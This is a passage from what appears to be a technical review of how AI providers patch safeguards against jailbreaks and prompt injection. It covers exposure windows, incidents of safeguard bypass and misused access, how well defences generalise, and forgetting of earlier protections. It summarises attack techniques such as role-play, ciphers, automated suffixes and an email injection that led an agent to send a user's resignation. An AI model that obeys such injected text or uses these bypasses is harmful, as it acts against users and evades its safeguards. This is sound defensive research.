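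OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company patches its browser agent, but not how long patching takes. The agent reads web pages and email and acts on the user's behalf, which exposes it to prompt injection. To find weaknesses, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. This attacker proposes an injection, sees in a simulator how the agent would respond, and revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. It can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't. After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the new version to all Atlas users.

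If a company finds and fixes an attack before anyone else uses it, the deployed model is never exposed to that attack. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how often this happens, because it gives no dates for the discovery or the start of training. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 October that users had already demonstrated several injections against Atlas, including one that used the clipboard. OpenAI announced its update on 22 December, but the update responded to attacks that the company had found internally, so the two months between these dates don't show how long a repair took.

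### Two dated incidents from 2026

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an unusually detailed timeline. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

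If the technique worked from the first day, the model was exposed to it for about three days, until Anthropic switched the model off. The 19 days until access returned don't measure the repair time, because Anthropic spent part of them reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. In its account, the company doesn't say when Amazon found the technique or when the new classifier was ready. Anthropic's own services came back on 1 July, but customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait for access to follow "as quickly as possible".

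Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. If Anthropic is right, the suspension and the new classifier blocked little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

The other incident has clearer times but involved an access flaw, not a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without classifiers to block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained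 it within 90 minutes, and closed it the same day. Those 90 minutes are less than half a percent of the two weeks that Mythos Preview was exposed. Closing off access requires no training data or retraining, so a jailbreak would have taken longer to fix, but even a full day of repair would have been a small part of the total exposure.

### When a short window is enough

Whether a window of a few days is acceptable depends on how much an attacker can do in that time. Suppose a harmful project needs n answers from the model and the attacker can make use of r answers a day. A window of W days is too short for the project if

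$$rW < n$$

If an attacker needs 60 answers but can use only one a day, because each question depends on the previous day's lab work, a three-day window provides only three of them. If the attacker needs only one answer, even a one-hour window may be too long.

Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that rapid response suits low-stakes failures. They add that the order of a user's attempts matters, because someone who tests a new jailbreak on a swear word before asking about weapons gives the provider a chance to notice it while the harm is still small.

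Anthropic bases its argument for its biological safeguards on the expectation that attackers need sustained help, and its tests suggest that even a good jailbreak yields answers slowly. In a 2025 public challenge, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic found that people who already had seven answers spent at least three more hours getting the last one.

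The argument could fail in several ways. An attacker might get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without the model, and in February 2026 Anthropic said it had no confident view on how likely this was. An attacker can also save the answers and continue when the next jailbreak appears. If a jailbreak is available one day in ten and the attacker gets one answer on each of those days, the 60-answer project would take about 600 days, but it would take much less time if the attacker could ask many questions in advance. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private may be able to use it for far longer than a few days. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the attacker would have to find the method well before all the bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks publicly.

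The condition is harder to meet in cybersecurity. Anthropic notes in its draft scale that a single output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, could justify a high rating even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. The attacker keeps that knowledge after the model is fixed. Prompt injection raises the same problem. In one demonstration, OpenAI planted instructions in an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. One success completes the harm, so a rapid fix can protect only later users.

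### Copies that nobody can update

All of these repairs depend on the provider controlling the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), people can download them and run the model themselves. The developer can later publish a corrected version or a better guard, but can't recall the old files. An attacker needs only one old copy, so that version stays exposed permanently.

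Guards offer little protection here, because the person running the model can leave them out. An attacker can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anthropic considers a version of this threat for its closed models, in which a thief steals the weights and distributes a copy without safeguards. It relies on security measures to prevent the theft and on shutting down any copy that becomes widely available. It doesn't suggest that updating a classifier would help, since the update would never reach the stolen copy.

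Updates to open models are still useful when the person running the model wants the protection. A bank that runs a downloaded model for its customers has good reason to install a new guard, and it stays exposed only until it does. Most owners of downloaded image classifiers also want the protection, because they are usually the people the attacker is trying to fool. With a jailbreak, however, the person running the copy can be the attacker, who would not want the update.

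## How far does a fix learned from a few examples reach?

A defence trained on a few attacks may stop only close copies of them, or it may also stop attacks that look quite different. This depends partly on how much the defender has to learn from. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers whose defenders get only ten attacked pictures per category. Those pictures give the defender more to learn from than a single jailbreak prompt would, but much less than the attack's algorithm would.

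| Defence | What the defender gets for each new attack | What the defence trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | One jailbreak | 1,000 attempted variants |
| Sangfor's guard | At least 30 examples and a written description | About 4,000 conversations, before filtering |
| Continual Adversarial Defense | Ten attacked pictures per category, with correct labels | The same pictures (100 in total on CIFAR-10) |
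| Continual robust training | The attack's algorithm | As many attacked pictures as the developer wants to make |

Suppose a provider trains a guard on a role-play jailbreak about identity theft. The easiest test uses new instances of the attack, such as the same role-play with a question about burglary. A harder test uses variants, such as a role-play with different characters and misspelt words. The hardest test uses a new type of attack, such as a request in cipher. RapidResponseBench covers the first two tests, and its fine-tuned guard cut attack success by 99.6% on new instances and 93.6% on variants. It doesn't cover new types, because the defender sees an example of each of the six attack types.

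Ming and colleagues reproduced attacks from published jailbreak methods, and the results give some evidence on both variants and new types. The table shows F1 scores on these attacks before and after the update that added each type, and on Sangfor's own test after that update.

| Jailbreak type | Published attack, version 0 | Published attack, just before the update | Published attack, just after | Sangfor's own test, just after |
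|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 74.8 | 74.8 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Role-play | 82.2 | 88.6 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 71.5 | 77.3 | 92.4 | 97.0 |

Each fix worked well on the published variant of the attack it targeted, scoring at most five points lower than on Sangfor's own test. As on Sangfor's tests, fixes for other threats helped much less. Four earlier updates raised the score on the published role-play attack by 6.5 points in total, and the role-play update then added 9.3. Five earlier updates raised the score on the mathematical-symbols attack by 5.8 points, and the update for that attack added 15.1.

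### Ten pictures per category

Continual Adversarial Defense leaves the original image classifier unchanged and trains a second classifier, the defence model, to handle attacked pictures. The defence model consists of a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that describes it, and an output layer, which turns that list into a score for each category.

Before release, the developer trains the defence model on pictures altered by a standard ℓ∞-bounded noise attack. The developer has the attack's algorithm, so it can generate plenty of examples. Later updates keep the feature extractor frozen and change only the output layer, because ten pictures per category are too few to retrain a whole network. It would probably memorise the pictures instead of learning the attack.

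When a new attack appears, the developer first discards any of the pictures that the defence model already classifies correctly. The developer then adds a new set of outputs to the model, one for each category. During training, a ship under the new attack counts as a different class from a ship under the old one. If y is the picture's ordinary category, N the number of categories and i the number of the new attack, the training label is

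$$y_i = y + N i$$

If there are ten categories and "ship" is category 8, a ship under the third new attack gets label 38. To classify a picture, the model takes the output with the highest score and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, the number of categories, so output 38 becomes 8, or "ship". The model doesn't have to identify the attack correctly, since output 28 would give the same answer.

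To make room for new classes among the old ones, the developer adds placeholder outputs for future attacks during the initial training, 80 of them for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Training pushes pictures of each real category into a tighter cluster, away from the placeholders. It also blends the internal features of pictures from different categories and assigns the blends to the placeholders. This keeps the space between the real clusters free, and the placeholders supply starting values for the new outputs.

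To preserve what the model learned from earlier attacks, the developer stores one average for each category under each attack:

$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi(x_k)$$

Here x₁ to x_K are the K attacked pictures of that category (ten, for a new attack), and φ is the feature extractor. Later updates use these averages as extra training examples, so the developer doesn't need to keep the pictures. This works only because the extractor is frozen, since the old averages would no longer match its features if it changed.

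Finally, a small network sets how much weight to give the original classifier and the defence model for each incoming picture. It learns to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones using artificial changes that don't come from any particular attack. For an unaltered picture, it should give most of the weight to the original classifier, which handles such pictures best.

Wang, Ling and colleagues tested the system against four attacks on CIFAR-10, removing these components one at a time. The complete system averaged 85.3% accuracy across the attacks. This fell to 71.8% without the reserved space and 78.5% without the stored averages. Removing the weighing network didn't affect accuracy on attacked pictures but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones from 95.8% to 55.9%.

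### Close relatives and more varied attacks

The main test of Continual Adversarial Defense used ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, and nine attacks that arrived one after another. All nine added ℓ∞-bounded noise, calculated from the original classifier's gradient in slightly different ways. Without a defence, the classifier got at most 0.2% of attacked pictures right. With it, the classifier got 81.9% to 83.7% right, depending on the attack. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 89.8% to 88.1%.

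Wang, Ling and colleagues also built a version that has no limits on examples or memory and trains a separate defence model for each attack. It did less than one percentage point better on average over the nine attacks. When a new attack closely resembles known ones, ten pictures per category seem nearly enough.

The results were worse when the attacks varied more. The CIFAR-10 sequence had three ℓ∞ attacks, then two ℓ2 attacks, then two that limit the sum of all the changes, then two that alter only a few pixels. The table gives average accuracy over the attacks seen so far.

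| Attacks met so far | Ten pictures per category | No limits on examples or memory |
|---|---|---|
| First noise attack only | 94.5% | Not listed |
| All three ℓ∞ attacks | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Plus two ℓ2 attacks | 84.8% | 94.9% |
| Plus two that limit the sum of changes | 82.1% | 94.6% |
| Plus two that alter only a few pixels | 78.2% | 95.2% |

The unlimited version stayed near 95%, so one system can handle these attacks despite their differences. The limited version's final score was 17 points lower because it had few examples, a frozen extractor and only averages as a record of old attacks. The final score is itself an average, so it doesn't distinguish new attacks the model learned poorly from old ones it forgot. It also doesn't cover warps or colour changes, which caused much of the trouble in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

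### Does protection level off?

If attacks have enough in common, a defence that has learned many of them might eventually stop new ones without an update. Wang, Ling and colleagues suggest their method could reach this point, which they call saturation. They tested the defence on four attacks it had never trained on. After the initial training, its average accuracy on these was already 71.9%. Four updates on other attacks raised it to 77.0%, an average gain of about 1.3 points per update.

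The researchers had too few real attacks to continue the experiment, so they generated artificial ones. Average accuracy on the same four unseen attacks rose to 80.2% after 10 artificial attacks, 86.1% after 20 and 88.7% after 30. Another 10 added less than 0.1 percentage points.

Accuracy levelled off on four attacks, but this is weak evidence that a defence could stop needing updates. The unseen attacks closely resembled the known ones, with the same limit on pixel changes and similar calculations, so the plateau gives little reason to expect protection against attacks that warp the image. In the work of Dai and colleagues, an update against warps lowered accuracy under a noise attack that the developer hadn't yet discovered.

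The artificial attacks also came from a single generator. Accuracy may have stopped rising because that generator was no longer producing new kinds of attack, even if real attackers still could. Wang, Ling and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few existing attacks to find the saturation point empirically.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker didn't know about the defence. The attacker knew the original classifier's design and training data, and aimed every altered picture at that classifier. Someone with a copy of the whole system could calculate changes that fool both classifiers and the weighing network. For example, a change that made the network treat an attacked picture as unaltered would send the picture back to the undefended classifier. The accuracies above 80% therefore can't be compared with the much lower ones that Dai and colleagues measured against an attacker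 who could see the defended model.

### Do new jailbreaks reuse old techniques?

A similar plateau would be more plausible for jailbreaks if attackers drew on a limited stock of techniques. For example, 20 techniques can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A provider could hardly collect examples of every combination, but it could train a guard on each technique. The guard would then stop new combinations if it could recognise a technique regardless of what else the prompt contained.

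Several recent catalogues describe jailbreaks as combinations of this kind. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the basic techniques primitives. Some primitives carry the harmful request and can work alone, while others transform the text, for example by encoding it. In the conversations analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most jailbreak attempts used several techniques at once. Role-play appeared most often in the combined attacks, with 331 uses, 240 of which were a single variety involving a virtual AI.

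Expert attackers also reuse techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers, and some combined several strategies.

Reuse among known jailbreaks doesn't show that all jailbreak techniques are known. Categories built from known attacks will fit those attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts published attacks into eight categories, but it selects existing techniques rather than developing new ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes the range of jailbreaks as large and still evolving, and its list leaves out dynamic jailbreaks, which can be powerful but are often more complex and expensive.

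In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested whether old categories fit newer jailbreaks. They started with an earlier scheme of three broad types and ten narrower patterns, and expanded the list to fifteen patterns as they labelled newer prompts. In this small collection, every new pattern fitted one of the three broad types except the ethical appeal, which gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

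Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become. In over two million conversations, they found that jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary chat. Complexity also stayed roughly stable over time among conversations with usable dates. But they measured features such as length, vocabulary and predictability, which could stay the same while attackers invented new techniques. They also identified jailbreaks by toxic language, so they might have counted some of the most inventive attacks, such as harmful requests disguised as polite technical questions, as normal conversations.

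### Tests on jailbreaks left out of training

Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether a detector can recognise a pattern it hasn't seen. They removed all the prompts labelled with one pattern, trained a small language model on the rest, and tested it on the removed prompts. They did this for each of the five patterns with enough examples.

| Pattern left out of training | Share detected |
|---|---|
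| Character role-play | 96% |
| Model told to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Model told to enter an unrestricted mode | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreak | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the patterns belong to the same broad type, so when one of them was removed, the training data still contained the other two. The detector did worst on the ethical appeal, the most distinctive of the five. A separate classifier, only somewhat more than 80% accurate, assigned most of the labels, so some examples of a removed pattern probably stayed in the training data. The collection excluded jailbreaks in other languages and those made of seemingly random characters.

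A detector can also score well by recognising where a prompt came from. Jailbreaks collected from one forum may share a vocabulary or layout that has nothing to do with how they work. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests for this with 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving one collection out of training each time. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUCs were 8 to 16.5 points higher in standard tests, where detectors are trained and tested on the same collections, than in tests on a collection left out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the features that most influenced the detectors' scores were shortcuts tied to particular collections.

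That finding strengthens the earlier doubt about RapidResponseBench, whose harmless prompts and jailbreaks came from different sources.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on jailbreaks in the order they appeared. The dataset covers ten months of 2023, with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This decline was slow enough that the detector could keep up by retraining every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels. With weekly retraining, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period while flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. Without retraining, it caught 95.8% at the same false positive rate.

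This supports the idea that jailbreaks written by people change gradually. But about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled repeatedly according to popularity and paired with different harmful requests. Many of the later prompts may therefore have reused templates already in the detector's training data. The collection also leaves out multi-turn jailbreaks and those written for a single request.

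### Where the reach ends

The regularly retrained detector did much worse when Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks that were absent from their collection. Both attacks use a computer search to find text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The detector caught 10% of the prompts that produced harmful answers for one attack and 14% for the other. Training on jailbreaks written by people helped little against these attacks, though a provider might block some of the prompts with a separate filter for nonsensical text.

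A request that a model has learned to refuse can still get through when it is structured differently. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with the same meaning but different structures, such as a request made in one message and the same request spread over several. The structure affected how safely models responded. The researchers propose a guard that first rewrites a prompt into a form that is easier to judge, which could extend existing training to more variants.

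Different jailbreaks also appear to work in different ways inside a model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a jailbreak would succeed. The predictions were at least 70% accurate on methods included in training. On a method left out, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. This makes it less likely that a single internal fix would stop all jailbreaks. The result is weaker evidence about guards, which have to recognise an attack but not predict whether it will work.

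Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, tried to extend a defence's reach by inventing attacks in advance. They extracted strategies from ten jailbreak papers and trained a language model to develop them further. One resulting attack split a harmful goal into a series of indirect technical questions. It closely resembled an existing multi-turn attack that wasn't in the ten papers, so developing known techniques can sometimes lead to an apparently new one.

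The researchers then trained the target model to refuse the invented attacks that had worked. After one round, the success rate of the attacking model's new attempts fell from 73% to 4%. But the success rate of a published attack from outside the ten papers fell only from 100% to 96%, then to 38% after a second round. These rates depend partly on how the researchers counted successes. At the start, a rule-based judge counted every attempt as successful, while a language model judged that most had failed. Four other attacks from outside the ten papers succeeded less than 4% of the time even before the training, so they are weak evidence of how far the protection extends.

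When earlier fixes don't stop a new type of jailbreak, the provider can still look for its effects. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that examines prompts after they have produced harmful answers. It replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten other harmful requests and flags the prompt if the new answers cover at least five categories of harm. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attacks, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can give the provider the examples needed to train a fix.

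## Does learning a new attack weaken protection against old ones?

Learning a new attack often weakens protection against old ones. In the continual robust training experiments, a classifier that learned to resist warps without replay lost about 24 points of accuracy under the noise it had trained on first. A neural network processes every input with the same parameters, so an update that lowers the loss under a new attack can change parameters that the older protection relied on.

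The effect is visible in a single training step. Let g_new be the list of numbers that record how fast the loss under the new attack rises as each parameter rises, and let g_old be the same list for the old attack. Training on the new attack changes the parameters by −ηg_new, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss under the old attack changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

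Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_new = (3, 1), g_old = (−2, 2) and η = 0.01. A step on the new attack alone lowers the loss under that attack by about 0.10 but raises the loss under the old one by 0.04. If the developer trains on both attacks, the step uses the sum, (1, 3), and the losses fall by 0.06 and 0.04. The model learns the new attack more slowly, but its protection against the old one also improves. If g_new and g_old pointed in exactly opposite directions, no small step could lower both losses.

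### Easy and hard attacks in sequence

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on one attack after another and measured how much of the earlier protection remained. Their two main attacks add noise with the same ℓ∞ limit. The easy attack, FGSM, calculates its noise in one step. The hard one, PGD, takes ten smaller steps on CIFAR-10 and recalculates after each. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both training orders.

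| Training method | Easy then hard: easy attack | Easy then hard: hard attack | Hard then easy: hard attack | Hard then easy: easy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.90% | 35.21% | 17.14% | 60.24% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.63% | 40.53% | 24.44% | 45.18% |
| Zhou and Hua's method | 53.39% | 44.12% | 43.00% | 52.26% |
| Both attacks together | 49.81% | 42.56% | 42.56% | 49.81% |

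A classifier given ordinary adversarial training forgot more when it learned the hard attack first. It ended with 17.14% accuracy under that attack, compared with 42.56% for a classifier trained on both attacks together. Zhou and Hua suggest that a classifier can easily overfit to a simple attack, learning a defence that works only against that attack. The unusually high 60.24% accuracy under the easy attack fits this explanation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training in the same order left 96.96% accuracy under the easy attack and only 2.56% under the hard one. A developer who patches a crude attack can therefore lose protection against a sophisticated one.

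The researchers also examined the features the network calculates from each picture. After ordinary adversarial training, dog pictures altered by one attack formed a different cluster from those altered by the other. The researchers argue that learning the new cluster makes the classifier forget the old one, and that a good defence would put all attacked dog pictures in the same cluster.

Their method needs no stored examples of old attacks, only a copy of the previous classifier, f_old. The developer makes two kinds of substitute for the old examples. One is a newly attacked picture x with random noise added, which the developer also rotates, crops, flips or partly erases. Call it x₁. The other, x₂, is a blend of two newly attacked pictures. If D measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, training minimises

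$$L_{\text{attack}}(x) + \lambda_1\big[D(f_{\text{old}}(x_1), f(x_1)) + D(f_{\text{old}}(x_2), f(x_2))\big] + \lambda_2\, D(f(x), f(x_1))$$

The first term trains the classifier on the new attack. The terms with λ₁ keep its outputs on the substitutes close to the previous classifier's. The last term trains it to give similar outputs for a picture and its perturbed copy, which pulls the clusters together.

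In the harder order, this method raised accuracy under the hard attack from 17.14% to 43.00%, slightly above the result of training on both attacks together. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that discourages changes to the parameters most important for earlier tasks, reached only 24.44%. In a longer sequence that ended with unaltered pictures, Zhou and Hua's method kept 42.35% accuracy under the hard attack, compared with 21.87% for ordinary training. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 76.66% compared with 84.59%.

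The substitutes work if they resemble what an old attack would have produced. This is plausible here because both attacks make small changes to the same original picture, but less so if the old attack was a warp and the new one is noise. Oddly, after ordinary training in the easier order, accuracy was slightly lower under the easy attack than under the hard one, which suggests that the ten-step attack didn't always find the most damaging change. Zhou and Hua add that their method's performance can fluctuate during training. On CIFAR-100, the method also had little room to improve on ordinary training in the harder order, which already had 20.89% accuracy under the hard attack, compared with 21.45% for training on both attacks together.

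### A higher average can hide new failures

Suppose a classifier withstands an attack on pictures 1 to 6 of a ten-picture test, and its successor withstands the attack on pictures 2 to 8. Robust accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, but picture 1 has lost its protection. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. They count flips by attacking the old and new models separately:

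$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pictures that the old model withstood and the new model does not}}{\text{all test pictures}}$$

Attacking each model separately matters because a change designed to fool the old model may fail on the new one even if a slightly different change would work.

Angioni and colleagues compared seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers to see what would happen if a developer replaced one with another that was more robust on average. Every replacement removed protection from between 2.5% and 6.3% of the test pictures. In the worst case, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35% because 7.2% of pictures gained protection while 6.3% lost it. The classifiers had different designs and were trained separately, so these losses came from replacing a model rather than from forgetting during an update, though the effect on a user whose picture loses protection is the same.

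Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new, more robust model and trains it further. For each picture with label y, the training finds a damaging version x′ within the attack's limits and minimises

$$\gamma\, L(y, f(x')) + \alpha\, d\big(f(x'), f_{\text{new}}(x')\big) + \beta\, \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{old}} \text{ classifies } x' \text{ correctly}\big]\, d\big(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

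Here d is half the squared distance between two models' logits, and the three weights add up to 1. The first term is the ordinary loss under attack. The second keeps the model close to the new model it started from, to preserve the improvement. The third keeps it close to the old model, but only where the old model was right. The table compares this method's average flip rates with those of simple replacement and two related methods.

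| Update method | CIFAR-10, ten updates | ImageNet, four updates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old model | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Match the old model on unaltered pictures | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Match the old model on attacked pictures | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 4.7% | 1.9% |

Matching the old model on unaltered pictures improved ordinary accuracy but destroyed much of the robustness. Robustness-congruent training did better, though its gains were small. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the flip rate in seven of the ten updates, but the average improvement of 0.2 points is smaller than the estimated error of a single measurement, about 0.5 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it lowered the rate in all four updates and also improved average robustness. When Angioni and colleagues applied four ImageNet updates in a row, each update removed protection from between 1.6%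 and 2.0% of pictures. Over all four, up to 7.2% of pictures could have lost protection at some point, although average robustness rose at every step.

### AdaptiveGuard and its trigger

*AdaptiveGuard* tests whether a guard for a language model can learn new jailbreaks without getting worse on ordinary prompts. The guard is built on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and updates itself when a prompt looks unfamiliar. It turns a prompt x into a list of numbers φ(x) and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

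$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much training prompts usually vary in each direction, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the guard trains on the prompt. In the best setting, the threshold was higher than the distances of 99% of the training prompts. With that setting, the trigger caught 95.5% of prompts from ten jailbreak types, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

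Each update changes only a small adapter and leaves the original parameters fixed. The researchers fed the guard one jailbreak at a time and tested it on 50 others of the same type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), compared with four for LlamaGuard. An update took 0.6 seconds. Prompts in a simple encoding or in Zulu took longer to learn than role-play templates.

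After the guard learned a jailbreak type using small adapters, its F1 score on 954 ordinary prompts was still about 85%, having moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. The score was 80% when the researchers updated all the parameters instead. Small adapters therefore seem to protect earlier performance better than updating all the parameters, at least for this guard.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether the guard forgets old jailbreaks. In the main tests, the researchers reset the guard before each jailbreak type. They also ran one sequence of all ten types without resetting and report 100% detection, but they tested each type right after the guard had learned it and didn't retest the first type after the tenth. The update prompts were also all jailbreaks, so a guard that learned to block anything unfamiliar would have scored the same.

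A separate weakness is that the trigger measures how unfamiliar a prompt looks, not whether the guard's answer is wrong. Suppose prompts lie on a line, with the average safe prompt at 0 and the average unsafe prompt at 10, and a prompt triggers an update if it is more than 3 away from both. An encoded jailbreak at −20 triggers an update. A plainly worded request for help with illegal gambling might be at 1, so close to the safe average that the guard lets it through and no update is triggered. This explains why the guard never adapted to two of Sangfor's six threats. A provider using this kind of trigger still needs user reports, or checks on the model's answers, to find these failures.

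### When the language model itself gets the updates

Forgetting can be much worse when the provider updates the language model instead of its guard. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, fixed safety problems in Llama-2-7B without changing its parameters, by training a patch of 50 vectors that the system places before every prompt. They trained patches to reduce toxic language, then gender bias, then harmful answers, and measured how often the model still produced toxic text on 120 prompts chosen to provoke it.

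| Patches | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Toxicity | 43% |
| Toxicity, then bias | 58% |
| Toxicity, then bias, then refusals | 85% |
| All three, with a separate block of vectors for each | 93% |
| All three, averaged after separate training | 99% |

Two later patches undid most of the first one's effect. The last patch worked well, raising the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 10% to 94%, so a test of only that patch would have looked like a success. Mixing old examples into the training didn't help much. After two patches, the toxic rate was 58% with or without them. Using a separate block for each problem did even worse because all the blocks still influenced the same answer, even though the training never altered the earlier blocks. These patches address different kinds of bad output rather than successive jailbreaks, and Llama-2 is an old model,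 so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

*COPA* comes closer to repeated attacks. The researchers updated an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B against nine types of prompt injection in turn. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, which compares protection at the end with protection just after each lesson:

$$B = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(m_{T,j} - m_{j,j}\big)$$

Here T is the number of attack types, and m_{i,j} is the share of attacks of type j that the model resists after learning type i. A negative B means the model has lost some protection against earlier attacks.

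The result depended heavily on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, B was −0.231, meaning that protection against earlier attack types fell by 23 points on average. With a reinforcement-learning method that scored the model's own new answers, B was +0.028. Both versions replayed examples from a store of only 60 pairs, most often choosing those where the model's preference for the safe answer was weakest. When the researchers chose stored examples at random instead, B was still slightly positive, at +0.003, but the final attack success rate was 16.3% instead of 3.5%. On other language models, the full method's B went as low as −0.052. Because B is an average, small gains on other attack types could mask a large loss on one.

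Wang, Qin and colleagues trained a language model to invent new jailbreaks. In each round, they retrained the original model on the successful attacks they had collected, instead of building on the previous update, to reduce forgetting. Before this training, one of six known attacks worked 68.5% of the time, and the other five worked 4% of the time or less. After the first round, none worked more than 0.5% of the time, and after the second, none worked at all in the tests. The retrained model's average score on general tests barely changed, but its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

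Training for other purposes can also erase safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem when customers fine-tune a safe model for their own tasks. Dark experience replay worked best of the remedies compared. It trains the model on old examples together with the outputs the model gave before fine-tuning.

### Four remedies compared

To preserve protection against old attacks, a developer can penalise changes to the model, replay old attacks, retrain on all the data or add a separate component for each attack. These methods differ in what the developer has to store and how long an update takes.

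| Remedy | What the developer keeps | Time for each update | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise change | The previous model | Short, with some extra calculation | The model still forgets, or learns the new attack less well |
| Replay old attacks | Attack algorithms or a sample of old prompts | Short if each batch samples a few old attacks | The sample misses part of an old attack |
| Retrain on everything | All past training data and the starting model | A full training run, which lengthens as data accumulate | The model stays exposed while it trains |
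| Add a component | One component for each attack | Short, with training only on the new attack | Components interfere, and running costs grow |

Retraining on all the data, old and new, is usually the safest choice for a small guard. Sangfor retrains its guard this way in about six hours, and scores on earlier threats have stayed high. For a large model, a full run may take too long, so replay combined with a penalty is more practical. A penalty alone suits a developer who can't keep old attack data, for example for privacy reasons, but how well it works depends on how similar the old and new attacks are.

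Whether separate components prevent forgetting depends on how the system combines them. If the components are independent filters and the system blocks any prompt that at least one of them flags, adding a filter can't let through anything the old ones blocked, but the filters' false alarms add up. The blocks of vectors tested by Arif and colleagues lacked this guarantee because each one could change the effect of the others. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a growing memory of safety rules guides a language model with fixed parameters. The old rules stay in the memory, but the model may apply them differently once new rules are added.

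### Testing each release against every past attack

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that established methods against forgetting have reduced it considerably but have no formal guarantees, so a developer has to check each update. Software companies do this with a regression suite, a collection of tests for every fault they have fixed, which they rerun before each release. For a language model, the suite would cover the newest jailbreak type and all past ones, and a new version would have to pass every test.

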